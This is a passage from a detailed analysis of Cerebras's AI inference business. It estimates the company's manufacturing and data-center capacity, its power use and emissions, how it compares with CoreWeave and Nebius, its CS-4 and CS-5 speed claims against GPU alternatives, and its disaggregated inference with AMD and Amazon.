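That is a small order for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the wafers. TSMC can process more than 16 million wafers a year across all its production lines, and Cerebras would need fewer than 10,000. Cerebras uses the 5-nanometer process, which accounts for only part of TSMC's capacity, but even if that part were only a twentieth, Cerebras would need little more than 1% of it. According to Zhitong Finance, Feldman told analysts in August that 5-nanometer wafers were cheaper and less scarce than newer ones, and that TSMC had given Cerebras the supply it needed.

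Cerebras uses no high-bandwidth memory, so it also avoids the shortage of advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, which joins that memory to the processor on a shared base. However, AMD's GPUs do use high-bandwidth memory, so any site that combines them with Cerebras's machines will still depend on its supply. Cerebras's advantage could also shrink with the CS-5, which has a new wafer. If that wafer uses TSMC's 3-nanometer process, Cerebras will have to compete with much larger customers for production capacity.

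Assembly is harder to check, because Cerebras's executives gave growth multiples on the August call but no number of machines. Komin said manufacturing capacity was already four times that of the first half of 2025. He expected it to grow more than tenfold during 2026, and said Cerebras had signed for enough factory space to increase it another three to four times in 2027. Together, these forecasts imply at least a thirtyfold increase in two years.

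The size of a thirtyfold increase depends on the starting point, and the 600-megawatt target implies a minimum for it. If production capacity grew exactly tenfold in 2026 and then tripled steadily during 2027, its average in 2027 would be 20 times its level at the start of 2026. To make all 12,100 wafers' worth of machines in 2027, Cerebras would need to have started 2026 making about 600 wafers' worth a year.

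Cerebras was probably above that rate. If all its spending on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 had gone to machines, it would have paid for 27 to 45 megawatts, or roughly 1,100 to 1,800 CS-3s. Even if only a third did, Cerebras was adding about 700 to 1,200 machines a year to its own cloud. Production may have been slower in January than the average for those six months, but these figures also leave out the machines Cerebras sold.

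Other buyers will take some of the output. Xie and colleagues' figure of more than $20 million for 40 systems comes to at least $500,000 per wafer. If Cerebras sold $900 million of hardware in 2027, about twice as much as in 2026, it would need up to 1,800 more wafers, plus those for Amazon's machines. Cerebras could probably still make enough if its factories expand as planned.

Three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, are carrying out the expansion, according to Futurum. The CS-4 should be easier for them to build than the CS-3 because it has half as many components and allows more automated assembly. Cerebras ships each wafer in a self-contained "backpack" that plugs into a power rack already in place at the site. The company says this cuts installation from days to hours.

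Futurum's main concern is reliability. The CS-4 puts twice as much power through the same kind of chip, while the manufacturers are increasing production of a new design. If a wafer fails, technicians can disconnect its backpack without draining the cooling system, but Cerebras needs a spare to replace it. A fleet of 13,800 wafers with 2% out of service would need about 280 spares. That is about ten days' production at 800 a month, so failures would have to be far more common to threaten the capacity target.

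Buildings therefore look like a tighter limit than factories. In November 2026, Cerebras had more machines than places to put them. A faster factory wouldn't solve that problem, though it would let Cerebras fill a delayed building quickly once it opened.

### Electricity over a year

A load of 600 megawatts running all year uses about 5.3 terawatt-hours, or 5.3 billion kilowatt-hours. That is about as much as 480,000 American homes use. Actual consumption will differ because machines draw less than their maximum when customers send fewer requests, and because cooling would add to the total if the 600 megawatts covers only IT power.

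| Average load | If 600 MW is facility power | If 600 MW is IT power, at a PUE of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3 TWh | 6.6 TWh |
| 80% | 4.2 TWh | 5.3 TWh |
| 60% | 3.2 TWh | 3.9 TWh |

OpenAI pays for its machines whether or not it uses them, so it has a reason to keep them busy. But people send fewer requests at night, and Cerebras can't balance the load perfectly between continents because its distance from some users matters too much. An average of 60% to 80% seems more realistic than 100%, so the likely range is roughly 3 to 5 terawatt-hours.

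Cerebras won't use that much in 2027, even if it meets its target, because most of the capacity will be added late in the year. If capacity stays at about 75 megawatts until July and then rises evenly to 600 by the end of December, it will average about 206 megawatts for the year. Cerebras would then use at most 1.8 terawatt-hours of electricity, or about 2.3 including cooling. The first full year at 600 megawatts would be 2028.

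The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. In November 2026, it projected about 1,000 for 2030 under governments' stated policies, compared with about 950 in its earlier base case. Cerebras's 5.3 terawatt-hours would be about 1.1% of the 2025 total, between 0.5% and 0.6% of either 2030 projection, and about 1% of the growth from 2025 to 2030. That is a noticeable share for a company whose live capacity in late 2026 was probably below 100 megawatts.

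The effect on a small power grid can be much larger. At full load, the 165 megawatts of computers planned for Mikkeli would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours a year before cooling. Finland uses roughly 85 terawatt-hours, so this one tenant would add nearly 2% to the country's consumption.

Electricity is still a small part of what OpenAI pays for. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year costs about $526,000, or 6% to 8% of OpenAI's minimum yearly price. Cerebras can therefore afford to pay somewhat more for power at a site that opens early. A six-month delay would cost it $3.3 million to $4.5 million in revenue per megawatt, equal to the cost of six to eight years of electricity.

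### Emissions and water

Carbon emissions depend mainly on where the machines run. Manitoba, Quebec and Norway get almost all their electricity from hydropower and wind, and France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Saskatchewan relies mostly on gas and coal. A gas-fired plant emits roughly 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so supplying a 50-megawatt site at full load would emit about 175,000 tonnes a year. The plants supplying the same site in Quebec would emit almost nothing.

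At the gas plant's rate, 5.3 terawatt-hours would cause about 2.1 million tonnes of emissions a year. Cerebras's total should be well below that if most of its foreign capacity is in Canada and the Nordic countries, as the known sites suggest. But a low average for the local grid can understate the emissions a new data center adds, because Quebec and Norway export electricity. The data center leaves them with less to sell to neighbors, who may burn more gas to replace it.

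Water use depends on how a site gets rid of its heat. Evaporating about 1.5 liters of water removes one kilowatt-hour of heat. If every site used only evaporation, 600 megawatts would use about 8 billion liters a year, enough to fill about 3,200 Olympic swimming pools. Sites that cool their water with fans and outside air consume hardly any of it. This is easiest in cold places such as Finland and Manitoba, and hardest during summer in Dallas or Alabama, where fan-cooled chillers need much more electricity.

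### Cerebras among the AI clouds

CoreWeave is the most useful company for comparison because it reports contracted and active power separately. At the end of September 2026, it had more than 4.6 gigawatts under contract and more than 1.7 active, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). About 37% of its contracted power was therefore active. Cerebras had 700 megawatts under contract in November. If 75 of those were active, an estimate based on its revenue, the share was about 11%.

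| Company | Under contract | Running |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | More than 4,600 MW | More than 1,700 MW |
| Nebius | 4,000 MW | Target of 800–1,000 MW connected by the end of 2026 |
| Cerebras | 700 MW | Roughly 65–87 MW, estimated from cloud revenue |

Nebius shows how quickly contracted capacity can grow. Converge Digest's *Nebius Builds Momentum with $17–19B Microsoft Deal and $3B Meta Contract* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the company was aiming for 2.5 gigawatts under contract by the end of 2026, with 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt connected. A year later it had 4 gigawatts under contract and was aiming for 5 by the end of December, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026) ("Revenue up 571% in a year, capital spending of $40–45 billion"). But some of the space it rents from other companies, including later stages of a project in New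 Jersey, had been delayed to the first half of 2027.

CoreWeave has been much better at opening sites than Cerebras. After its first quarter, it had just over 1 gigawatt active across close to 50 data centers and aimed for more than 1.7 gigawatts by the end of the year, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It reached that target three months early, adding roughly 700 megawatts in half a year, which is more than Cerebras has to add in the five quarters to the end of 2027.

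CoreWeave's record shows that a company renting many mid-sized sites can add capacity at the pace Cerebras needs, about 105 megawatts a quarter. CoreWeave's active sites averaged only about 20 megawatts each. But it had years of practice and could use halls designed for ordinary GPUs. Even so, it added only about 200 megawatts in the third quarter, while it signed contracts for more than 900. It also kept its year-end target for active power at just over 1.85 gigawatts, even as it raised its revenue forecast.

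Feldman told analysts in August that Cerebras's cloud would become one of the largest for AI outside the hyperscalers. With 600 megawatts running, it could be, depending on how many companies count as "largest." It would still be far behind CoreWeave, which expected most of the 3.5 gigawatts it had under contract in the spring to be online by the end of 2027. A one-gigawatt campus, like those some AI companies are building, would also use more power than all of Cerebras's sites together.

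The gap is smaller in money than in megawatts. CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion equals about $9 million a year per active megawatt, close to the minimum of $6.7 million to $8.9 million that OpenAI pays Cerebras. New customers are paying far more. Nebius's third-quarter contracts were worth over $25 million per megawatt per year, and CoreWeave's management said prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter. Cerebras and OpenAI agreed on their price in December 2025, before these increases.

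If other customers paid more than OpenAI, Cerebras would also have had less capacity running than the 65 to 87 megawatts estimated from its revenue. OpenAI accounted for about $72 million of third-quarter revenue, and other customers for about $73 million of core cloud revenue. If those customers paid Nebius's price of $25 million per megawatt per year, they were using only about 12 megawatts. Adding OpenAI's 32 to 43 megawatts would bring the total to 44 to 55. Nebius's price is probably too high for customers who signed earlier, so the true figure may lie between the two ranges. At 50 megawatts, Cerebras would have to multiply its running capacity by 12 to reach 600.

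## Fourfold speed: measurements and planned chips

Two doublings would take Cerebras to four times the CS-3's speed. The CS-4 provides the first by running the CS-3's chip at twice the clock rate, and the second depends on the CS-5's new chip. If the CS-5 meets Cerebras's targets, its speedup over the CS-3 will be well over fourfold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but could be less than fourfold on a smaller model.

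### The first doubling: the same chip at twice the clock

The CS-4's wafer, which Cerebras calls the WSE-3 Turbo, is the WSE-3 with a faster clock, the signal that sets how many steps per second the circuits take. Gear Live reports that the clock went from about 1.4 to 2.8 gigahertz, while the transistors, cores, memory and manufacturing process stayed the same. Each core reads from its own memory in step with the clock, so memory bandwidth doubled too.

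| Per wafer | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | About 1.4 GHz | About 2.8 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 21.6 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Memory (SRAM) | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Data rate to other machines | 1.2 Tbit/s | 2.4 Tbit/s |
| Delay between wafers | 5 microseconds | 3 through a switch, 2 by direct link |

The power a chip uses for switching rises in proportion to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage. A faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which increases the power further. Doubling the clock and raising the voltage by 20%, for example, would nearly triple the power. Cerebras says the CS-4 delivers nearly twice the power at almost the same voltage. This suggests that the WSE-3's transistors could always have run faster, and that the CS-3's power supply and cooling limited their speed.

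Doubling the power at the same voltage doubles the current, and the heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current. If the wafer runs at 0.8 volts, for example, 43 kilowatts requires more than 50,000 amps. The CS-4's power supplies therefore send electricity to the backpack at 54.5 volts, which keeps the current much smaller, and converters about half a millimeter from the wafer lower the voltage. On a typical GPU board, the low-voltage current travels about 50 millimeters. Cerebras compares this design with GPUs rather than with the CS-3, so the comparison doesn't show how much the design improved between generations.

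Almost all of that power becomes heat. Spread over the wafer, it comes to as much as 93 watts per square centimeter, up from about 50 in the CS-3. Water flowing through metal cold plates carries the heat away. Each backpack measures the water's flow and temperature and adjusts the flow accordingly. At the flow rates Xie and colleagues gave before the launch, the water would warm by about 4°C in a CS-3 and 9°C in a CS-4.

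Cerebras probably can't double the clock speed a second time. That would raise it to 5.6 gigahertz, which few processors reach even with a handful of cores, and would at least double the heat again. As The Next Web points out, the 2027 system will have to get its speed from new chips.

### Speeds by model

The most useful model for comparisons is gpt-oss-120b, which many companies offer. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and anyone can download its roughly 120 billion weights. Cerebras reported a speed of 3,000 tokens per second for the model when its service ran on CS-3s (insideHPC, *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model*, 2025). In its CS-4 launch announcement, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 4,400.

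Outside measurements of Cerebras's public service are lower. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares companies that serve the model, set to reason only briefly. It found 1,652 tokens per second on Cerebras, the fastest of the services tested.

Other hardware is catching up on speed. NVIDIA sells the Groq 3 LPX, an accelerator designed for fast decode that works alongside its GPUs. In *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026) measured ordinary GPUs running TileRT, software that makes them answer a single user faster. They used SemiAnalysis's public InferenceX benchmark and GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights.

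| Model | System | Tokens per second for one user | Evidence | Date and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | CS-3 | 3,000 | Reported by Cerebras | August 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Cerebras's public service | 1,652 | Measured by Artificial Analysis | Undated, brief reasoning |
| gpt-oss-120b | Eigen AI's service | 681 | Measured by Artificial Analysis | Undated, brief reasoning |
| gpt-oss-120b | Fireworks's service | 615 | Measured by Artificial Analysis | Undated, brief reasoning |
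| gpt-oss-120b | CS-4 | Over 4,400 | Reported by Cerebras | August 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B | CS-5 | Up to 10,000 | Cerebras's target | 2027 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Measured by Artificial Analysis, published by Nvidia | Undated, 100,000-token context |
| GLM-5 | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | 340 | Measured by InferenceX | August 2026, 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out |
| GLM-5 | Eight B200 GPUs with TileRT | 494 | Measured by InferenceX | August 2026, 1,000 tokens in, 1,000 out |
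| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras, probably CS-3s | 750 | Reported by Cerebras | August 2026 |
| Models above 10 trillion weights | CS-4 | Over 1,000 | Reported by Cerebras | August 2026 |
| Largest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | CS-5 | Up to 5,000 | Cerebras's target | 2027 |

On gpt-oss-120b, the first doubling looks more like a 47% gain, from 3,000 to 4,400. The figures come from different dates and perhaps different prompts, so the comparison is rough. Cerebras calls the CS-4 "up to twice as fast," which would put the CS-3 at about 2,200 on the August 2026 prompts.

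Whether the CS-5 could reach fourfold speed on this model depends on the baseline. If it hit its target of 10,000 exactly, it would be 3.3 times as fast as a baseline of 3,000, or 4.5 times as fast as a baseline of 2,200. On GPT-5.6 Sol, going from 750 to 5,000 would be a gain of 6.7 times, so Cerebras could miss that target by 40% and still reach fourfold speed.

Cerebras's figure of 3,000 tokens per second is also far above Artificial Analysis's 1,652. The operator of a public service may accept a lower speed to serve more customers at once, which could also explain GPT-5.6 Sol's 750. Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-3 can reach 2,000 tokens per second on frontier models and a CS-4 nearly 4,000. If those estimates applied to the very largest models, the CS-5's target of 5,000 would be only about a quarter faster than the CS-4. The estimates probably apply to somewhat smaller models,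 or to machines serving few users.

The outside evidence covers only a small part of what Cerebras runs. Artificial Analysis lists two entries for the company's service, both for gpt-oss-120b with different amounts of reasoning. These measurements can't confirm the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the measured speed of 1,652 is too low to confirm the CS-4's 4,400.

Measurements by Artificial Analysis also show why four times the speed won't make every answer arrive four times sooner. When the model reasons briefly, users of Cerebras's service wait 0.71 seconds for an answer to begin, and a 400-token answer then takes 0.24 seconds to write at 1,652 tokens per second. Part of the initial wait is reasoning, which a faster machine shortens, but the rest is prompt processing, queueing and network delay. Speed helps most with long chains of reasoning and with agents that call a model many times. On the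 model's high reasoning setting, Artificial Analysis found that Cerebras finished an average test task in 0.9 minutes, compared with 3.0 for SambaNova and 3.7 for Groq, two other makers of specialized chips.

### What limits speed

Wafers that share a model work on each token in turn, and the last one sends the finished token back to the first. While one wafer works on a user's token, the others serve other users. Adding wafers therefore makes room for a larger model or more users, but it doesn't speed up anyone's answer. The time for one token is roughly:

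time per token = (data read ÷ memory bandwidth of one wafer) + (number of hops × delay per hop) + arithmetic and other delays

Reading the data should take almost no time on these machines. Shan and colleagues estimate that GLM-5 requires reading about 42 gigabytes per token when each weight takes eight bits. At full bandwidth, that would take 2 microseconds on a CS-3 wafer and 1 microsecond on a CS-4.

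Generating a token for one user can rarely use the full bandwidth, because each core can read only its own memory and a model's layers run one after another. If each layer has its own area of the wafer, most cores are idle for that user at any moment. A CS-3 core takes about 2 microseconds to read all its memory, so 80 layers could take up to 160 microseconds. A CS-4 would take half as long.

Delays between wafers matter more as models grow. At 5,000 tokens per second, the system has 200 microseconds for each token. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro would need roughly 40 wafers, so each token would make about 40 hops, including the return to the first wafer.

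| Delay per hop | Time for 40 hops | Left for everything else at 5,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 microseconds (CS-3) | 200 microseconds | Nothing |
| 3 microseconds (CS-4, through a switch) | 120 microseconds | 80 microseconds |
| 2 microseconds (CS-4, direct link) | 80 microseconds | 120 microseconds |

A CS-3 cluster of this size could not produce 5,000 tokens per second one at a time, however fast its chips were. The CS-4's direct links make that speed possible in principle, but the rest of the work would still have to get much faster.

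At 750 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol takes 1,333 microseconds per token. If it also uses 40 wafers, hops account for 200 of those microseconds and everything else for 1,133. On a CS-4 with direct links, the hops would take 80 microseconds and the rest about 567, for a speed of about 1,500 tokens per second, the promised doubling. But to reach 5,000 tokens per second with the same links, the CS-5 would have to cut the 567 microseconds to 120, nearly a fivefold improvement.

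Cerebras could also produce several tokens per pass through speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all together and keeps those that fit its own predictions. If it keeps three per pass on average, 5,000 tokens per second allows 600 microseconds for each pass, and 40 hops of 2 microseconds would use only 13% of that. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. Routine computer code is easier to draft than unusual prose, so a system rated at "up to" 5,000 tokens per second might reach that speed on some requests and be much slower on others.

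Using fewer wafers would also help. Xie and colleagues expect OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol's context to about 256,000 tokens instead of a million, since shorter conversations need less memory and therefore fewer wafers. Splitting each layer among several wafers could let them work on the same token at once, but Xie and colleagues consider even a 3-microsecond delay between wafers too long for this, and some of Cerebras's competitors quote their delays in nanoseconds.

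The same arithmetic makes Cerebras's claim for very large models plausible. A model with 10 trillion weights at four bits each would fill at least 114 wafers. With direct links, the hops between them would take about 230 microseconds. Cerebras advertises 1,000 tokens per second in *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026), which allows one millisecond per token, so most of that time would remain available. A model with 50 trillion weights, which Cerebras also says its systems can support, would need at least 568 wafers. The hops alone would limit it to under 900 tokens per second, unless each pass produced several tokens.

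In the longer term, Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips on the wafer in its CS-6. Each wafer could then hold much more of a model, so a token would move between wafers fewer times. The CS-6 comes after the CS-5, so it is unlikely to help with the 2027 target.

### "Up to 30 times faster" than GPUs

Cerebras's claim that the CS-4 is up to 30 times faster than GPU systems is reasonable for ordinary GPU services but not for the fastest ones. According to StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4*, the company bases the claim on running gpt-oss-120b at more than 4,400 tokens per second. Dividing 4,400 by 30 gives about 147 tokens per second for the GPU systems, which Cerebras did not name.

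GPU operators often choose speeds in that range to keep costs down. NVIDIA advertises the low cost of its GB300 racks when they run at 116 tokens per second for each user. SemiAnalysis's *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* ranks GPUs at a speed of only 50 tokens per second. Xie and colleagues also find the claim fair, because they expect Blackwell GPUs to reach about 100 tokens per second in normal use and 200 at most. However, their figures are estimates, and SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, praised the CS-4 in Cerebras's launch announcement.

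A customer who cares about speed would compare Cerebras with the fastest GPU service instead. Fireworks, which runs models on GPUs, reached 615 tokens per second in Artificial Analysis's test, so the CS-4, at 4,400, would be about seven times as fast. Even that ratio favors Cerebras, because it compares the company's own figure for a new machine with an outside measurement of a public service. Cerebras's public service is 2.7 times as fast as Fireworks's, and would be about 5 times as fast if moving to the CS-4 doubled its speed.

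The claim also seems to build on Cerebras's earlier statement that it served gpt-oss-120b at 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud, since doubling that gives roughly 30. But GPU services have become faster since then, and the earlier comparison was with the median service rather than the fastest.

The more relevant figure for OpenAI's users is the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode on Cerebras, which The Next Web puts at roughly 14 times the normal speed. If that refers to the 750 tokens per second, the normal mode runs at about 54.

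### Faster software for GPUs

TileRT shows that GPUs have been much slower than their memory allows. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, and GLM-5 requires reading 42 gigabytes per token, which would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. The best result with conventional software at the same precision was 136 tokens per second, with short prompts.

Most of the lost time arises because a GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. It has to start each kernel, coordinate it with the other GPUs and store its result in memory before the next can begin. With hundreds of users, these delays are small compared with the useful work, but with one user they take up most of the time.

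TileRT combines the whole model into a single program that stays on the GPUs. While some parts of a GPU calculate, others fetch the next weights or exchange results with neighboring GPUs. Shan and colleagues measured 494 tokens per second with short prompts and 340 with longer ones, which is 3.6 and 3 times the best conventional results at the same precision. Conventional systems that store the weights in four bits reached 256 and 181 tokens per second, so TileRT was 1.9 times as fast as those in both cases.

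At this speed, the tested version of TileRT can write an answer for only one user at a time on each group of eight GPUs. Developers also have to adapt TileRT to each new model, and so far it supports only a few. But Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for the fast versions of their models, on GPUs they would have needed anyway.

Shan and colleagues argue that this flexibility threatens Cerebras more than the speed itself. A company with GPUs can assign some of them to fast answers in the morning and return them to ordinary work in the afternoon. With Cerebras's machines, it has to decide when it orders the hardware how much fast computing it will need. Ordering too much leaves expensive machines idle, while ordering too little means turning away customers who would have paid extra.

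This argument is strongest for buyers who would be satisfied with a few hundred tokens per second. For higher speeds, GPU memory bandwidth is still a barrier, because software can approach the limit it sets but can't raise it. TileRT already reaches about a third of that limit on short prompts. Storing the weights in four bits instead of eight would double the limit, and each new generation of GPUs multiplies memory bandwidth by two to three. But the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved, so actual speeds will probably rise more slowly than the limit.

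Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX is a more direct threat to Cerebras's lead. It already reaches about a third of the CS-5's target speed on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model from Google, with a context of 100,000 tokens. Long contexts slow a system down because it has to read a larger KV cache for every token it generates. Cerebras did not specify a context length for its target of 10,000 tokens per second, so the CS-5's advantage on long documents could be smaller than threefold.

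TileRT's results also suggest that Cerebras could get part of its fourfold gain from software. If better programs can double or triple the speed of GPUs, they might also speed up a CS-4, although Cerebras's chips already avoid many of the delays that TileRT removes.

### From the CS-4 to the CS-5

Cerebras said in August that it would begin shipping the CS-4 by the end of September, and Sacra's *Cerebras Systems* reports that the first shipments began in the third quarter. These shipments were probably small. On November 13, 凤凰网 reported that the CS-4 was about to enter volume production and that the next system was in testing. A misprint leaves out that system's number, but it is almost certainly the CS-5.

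"In testing" could mean that Cerebras had finished wafers in its laboratory, or only that it was testing parts of the design. Chipmakers often need about a year to go from the first working chips to large shipments, so a launch in the second half of 2027 is realistic if Cerebras had working wafers in November 2026, and the schedule is tight if it didn't. Its August preview of the CS-5 gave speed targets but no clock rate, memory size or power draw for the new wafer.

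Volume production of the CS-4 began about three months after its launch. At that pace, Cerebras would have little time to install CS-5s before the end of 2027. The table assumes that Cerebras then makes 800 wafers a month, the rate it needs to fill its new capacity, and that a CS-5 wafer draws 43 kilowatts, the same as a CS-4 wafer. That comes to about 35 megawatts a month.

| CS-5 launch | Start of volume production | CS-5 capacity by the end of 2027 | Share of 600 MW |
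|---|---|---|---|
| Start of July 2027 | Start of October | About 105 MW | 17% |
| Mid-August 2027 | Mid-November | About 50 MW | 9% |
| October 2027 or later | 2028 | First units only | Close to zero |

Cerebras plans to keep expanding production, so it may be making more than 800 wafers a month by then. At 1,200 a month, the July launch would give about 155 megawatts, or about a quarter of the total. But three months may be too short for the CS-5, because the CS-4 used a wafer that Cerebras had already been making for years. A tenth or less therefore seems more likely. Most customers would still be using CS-4s and CS-3s at the end of 2027, even if the CS-5 arrived on time and met its speed targets.

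Cerebras's reusable rack, Nexus, could raise that share. Gear Live reports that it is meant to hold the CS-4, CS-5 and CS-6 in turn. Cerebras could fill a hall that opens in late 2027 with CS-5s from the start, so some construction delays would make the fleet faster on average.

Cerebras could also replace the CS-4 backpacks in its existing racks with CS-5 ones. If it still has more machines than space, this may be the quickest way to get more computing out of its buildings, and it could sell the used backpacks to customers with room in their own data centers. Otherwise, replacing them would make little sense, since a CS-4 would be less than two years old and still earning money, and a new CS-5 would add more computing in an empty rack. The building would have to provide enough electricity and cooling for the new wafers, and if they drew much more than 43 kilowatts each, Cerebras might have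 to leave some positions empty. The CS-3s can't take the new backpacks, so upgrading them would mean replacing the whole machine.

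## Twentyfold throughput and the energy used per token

A data center with a fixed power supply can serve more people only by producing more tokens per megawatt. In November 2026, Cerebras reported a fivefold gain in tokens per megawatt after it began using GPUs to process prompts for its CS-3s. It needs new machines to achieve the rest of the twentyfold gain it forecast for the end of 2027. The CS-4 may add little to this figure, because it draws nearly twice the power to run twice as fast.

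### Where a factor of 20 could come from

Xie and colleagues estimate that about 40 CS-3s would serve 256 DeepSeek V4 Pro requests at once. Those systems would draw roughly a megawatt. If each user received 750 tokens per second, the speed Cerebras reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the total would be 192,000 tokens per second. At that rate, 600 megawatts would serve about 154,000 users at once. With 20 times the throughput, the same power would serve about 3 million.

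Neither Feldman nor Komin broke the forecast down in August or specified whether they meant throughput per wafer or per megawatt. An analyst asked whether a twentyfold gain would make disaggregated inference unnecessary. According to Zhitong Finance's transcript, Feldman answered that Cerebras is trying to improve both its own systems and the combined ones. His answer doesn't make clear whether the twentyfold gain includes the fivefold gain from GPUs. It probably does, because a fivefold gain multiplied by two annual doublings is 20.

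| Step | Gain per wafer | Gain per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs read the prompts | 5 | 5 |
| CS-3 to CS-4 | 2 | 1.06 |
| CS-4 to CS-5 | 2 | 3.8 needed |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The second column uses Xie and colleagues' power estimates of 23 kilowatts for a CS-3 and about 43 for each wafer in a CS-4. This column matters most for a company short of power and buildings. On these figures, the CS-5 would have to deliver almost four times the CS-4's throughput per watt. Moving from TSMC's 5-nanometer process to its 3-nanometer one would cut power by roughly a third at the same speed, which would raise throughput per watt about 1.5 times. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from the chip's design or better software.

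### How a request moves from GPU to wafer

Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, describes the software that connects the two kinds of machine. A request goes through four steps:

1. A routing program picks a GPU to read the prompt and a group of wafers with room for the conversation.
2. The GPU processes the prompt and produces the KV cache, using ordinary open-source software such as vLLM or SGLang.
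3. KV Portal, a Cerebras program, copies the cache to the wafers over the network. It uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write into another's memory without going through the operating system.
4. The wafers write the answer one token at a time and extend the cache as they go.

The third step adds a delay that a single machine wouldn't have. For gpt-oss-120b, the cache takes about 37 kilobytes per prompt token, so a 100,000-token prompt produces 3.7 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit network link takes about 74 milliseconds to carry that, long enough for Cerebras's public service to write about 120 tokens. The GPU can avoid much of this delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready.

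In exchange, the wafers no longer have to stop generating one user's answer to process another user's prompt. Cerebras says these interruptions are why, in some services, a typical request takes half a second but one in twenty takes three seconds or more.

GPUs are better at reading prompts because they do more arithmetic per watt. The Next Web puts a CS-4 wafer at 25 petaflops, or 25 quadrillion operations per second, in dense 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 0.6 petaflops per kilowatt, compared with 1.3 for Nvidia's GB300 rack, which does about 180 petaflops at the same precision and draws 135 kilowatts. Cerebras's own figure for the wafer, 250 petaflops, is for sparse arithmetic, which skips zeros.

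An advantage of little more than two to one can't explain a fivefold gain, though. The gain per megawatt is roughly:

gain = 1 ÷ (share of work left on the wafers + share moved ÷ GPU advantage)

If reading prompts took 90% of the wafers' energy and GPUs did it 2.3 times as efficiently, the gain would be only twofold. A fivefold gain would require the GPUs to be nearly ten times as efficient. Four-bit arithmetic could account for much of the difference, since GPUs run it several times faster than 16-bit arithmetic and gpt-oss-120b stores most of its weights in four bits. The wafers probably also lost time switching between reading prompts and writing responses.

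| Share of the wafers' energy spent on prompts | Gain per megawatt if GPUs are ten times as efficient |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 80% | 3.6 |
| 90% | 5.3 |
| 95% | 6.9 |

The fivefold figure therefore depends on the kind of requests customers send. A coding agent that reads a large program and changes three lines benefits a great deal, much more than a model that reads a short question and reasons for thousands of tokens. If a service spends only half its energy on prompts, no GPU could more than double its throughput.

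### AMD, Amazon and Nvidia

Cerebras has announced combined systems with three chipmakers. Only the AMD version has a published measurement.

| Chip for prompts | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence on throughput | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Instinct GPUs | In production with CS-3s in Cerebras's cloud | Fivefold gain per megawatt, measured by Cerebras on gpt-oss-120b | Wide deployment by the end of 2027 |
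| Amazon Trainium | Early access for AWS | Fivefold gain expected | Bedrock launch in the first quarter of 2027 |
| Nvidia GB300 | First deployments begun in customers' data centers | No figures published | Cerebras's cloud by the end of 2026 |

#### AMD

In August, Feldman told analysts that combined inference was running in the company's laboratory and would be available in the fourth quarter. Cerebras met that deadline. On November 17, Talpade announced that AMD Instinct GPUs were processing prompts for CS-3s in a production service.

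The measurement comes from one afternoon, November 14, on a service shared by many customers. When Cerebras turned on the GPUs, throughput per megawatt rose to about five times its previous level, with no loss of speed per user. This is much better evidence than the company had in August, but a shared service's throughput also depends on how many requests arrive. The comparison is fair only if the machines were fully busy before and after the change, and Talpade doesn't say how busy they were.

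The test also used a fairly small model. The fivefold figure for large models comes from AMD (2026), which modeled a Helios rack combined with Cerebras wafers and compared it with wafers alone, both running the trillion-weight model Kimi 2.6 at comparable speeds. The two fivefold results support each other only weakly, because they involve different models and probably different GPUs. Talpade doesn't identify the production GPUs as Helios, and in August Feldman mentioned AMD's older 355 GPU as an alternative. If the service uses the 355, Helios could improve on the result.

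Cerebras plans to use combined inference across "hundreds of megawatts" by the end of 2027. That total includes partners' data centers, so combined inference may run on well under half of Cerebras's own 600 megawatts.

#### Amazon

Amazon's version pairs its Trainium chips with CS-3s. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the two communicate through Amazon's Elastic Fabric Adapter, a network device that also bypasses the operating system. The CS-4 has replaceable network modules. Xie and colleagues believe Cerebras designed them partly so that Amazon could connect its own adapters.

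This version is late. In March 2026, Amazon (2026) planned to launch Cerebras's fast inference on Bedrock within a couple of months, but by August Cerebras expected to bring the combined system there in the first quarter of 2027. Talpade lists AWS, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute among the partners with early access, so Amazon has the software but hasn't opened the service to its customers.

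In March, Cerebras (2026) described the expected gain differently, as five times the high-speed capacity "in the same hardware footprint." That claim is about space rather than electricity, so a system could meet it and still produce less than five times as many tokens per megawatt.

#### Nvidia

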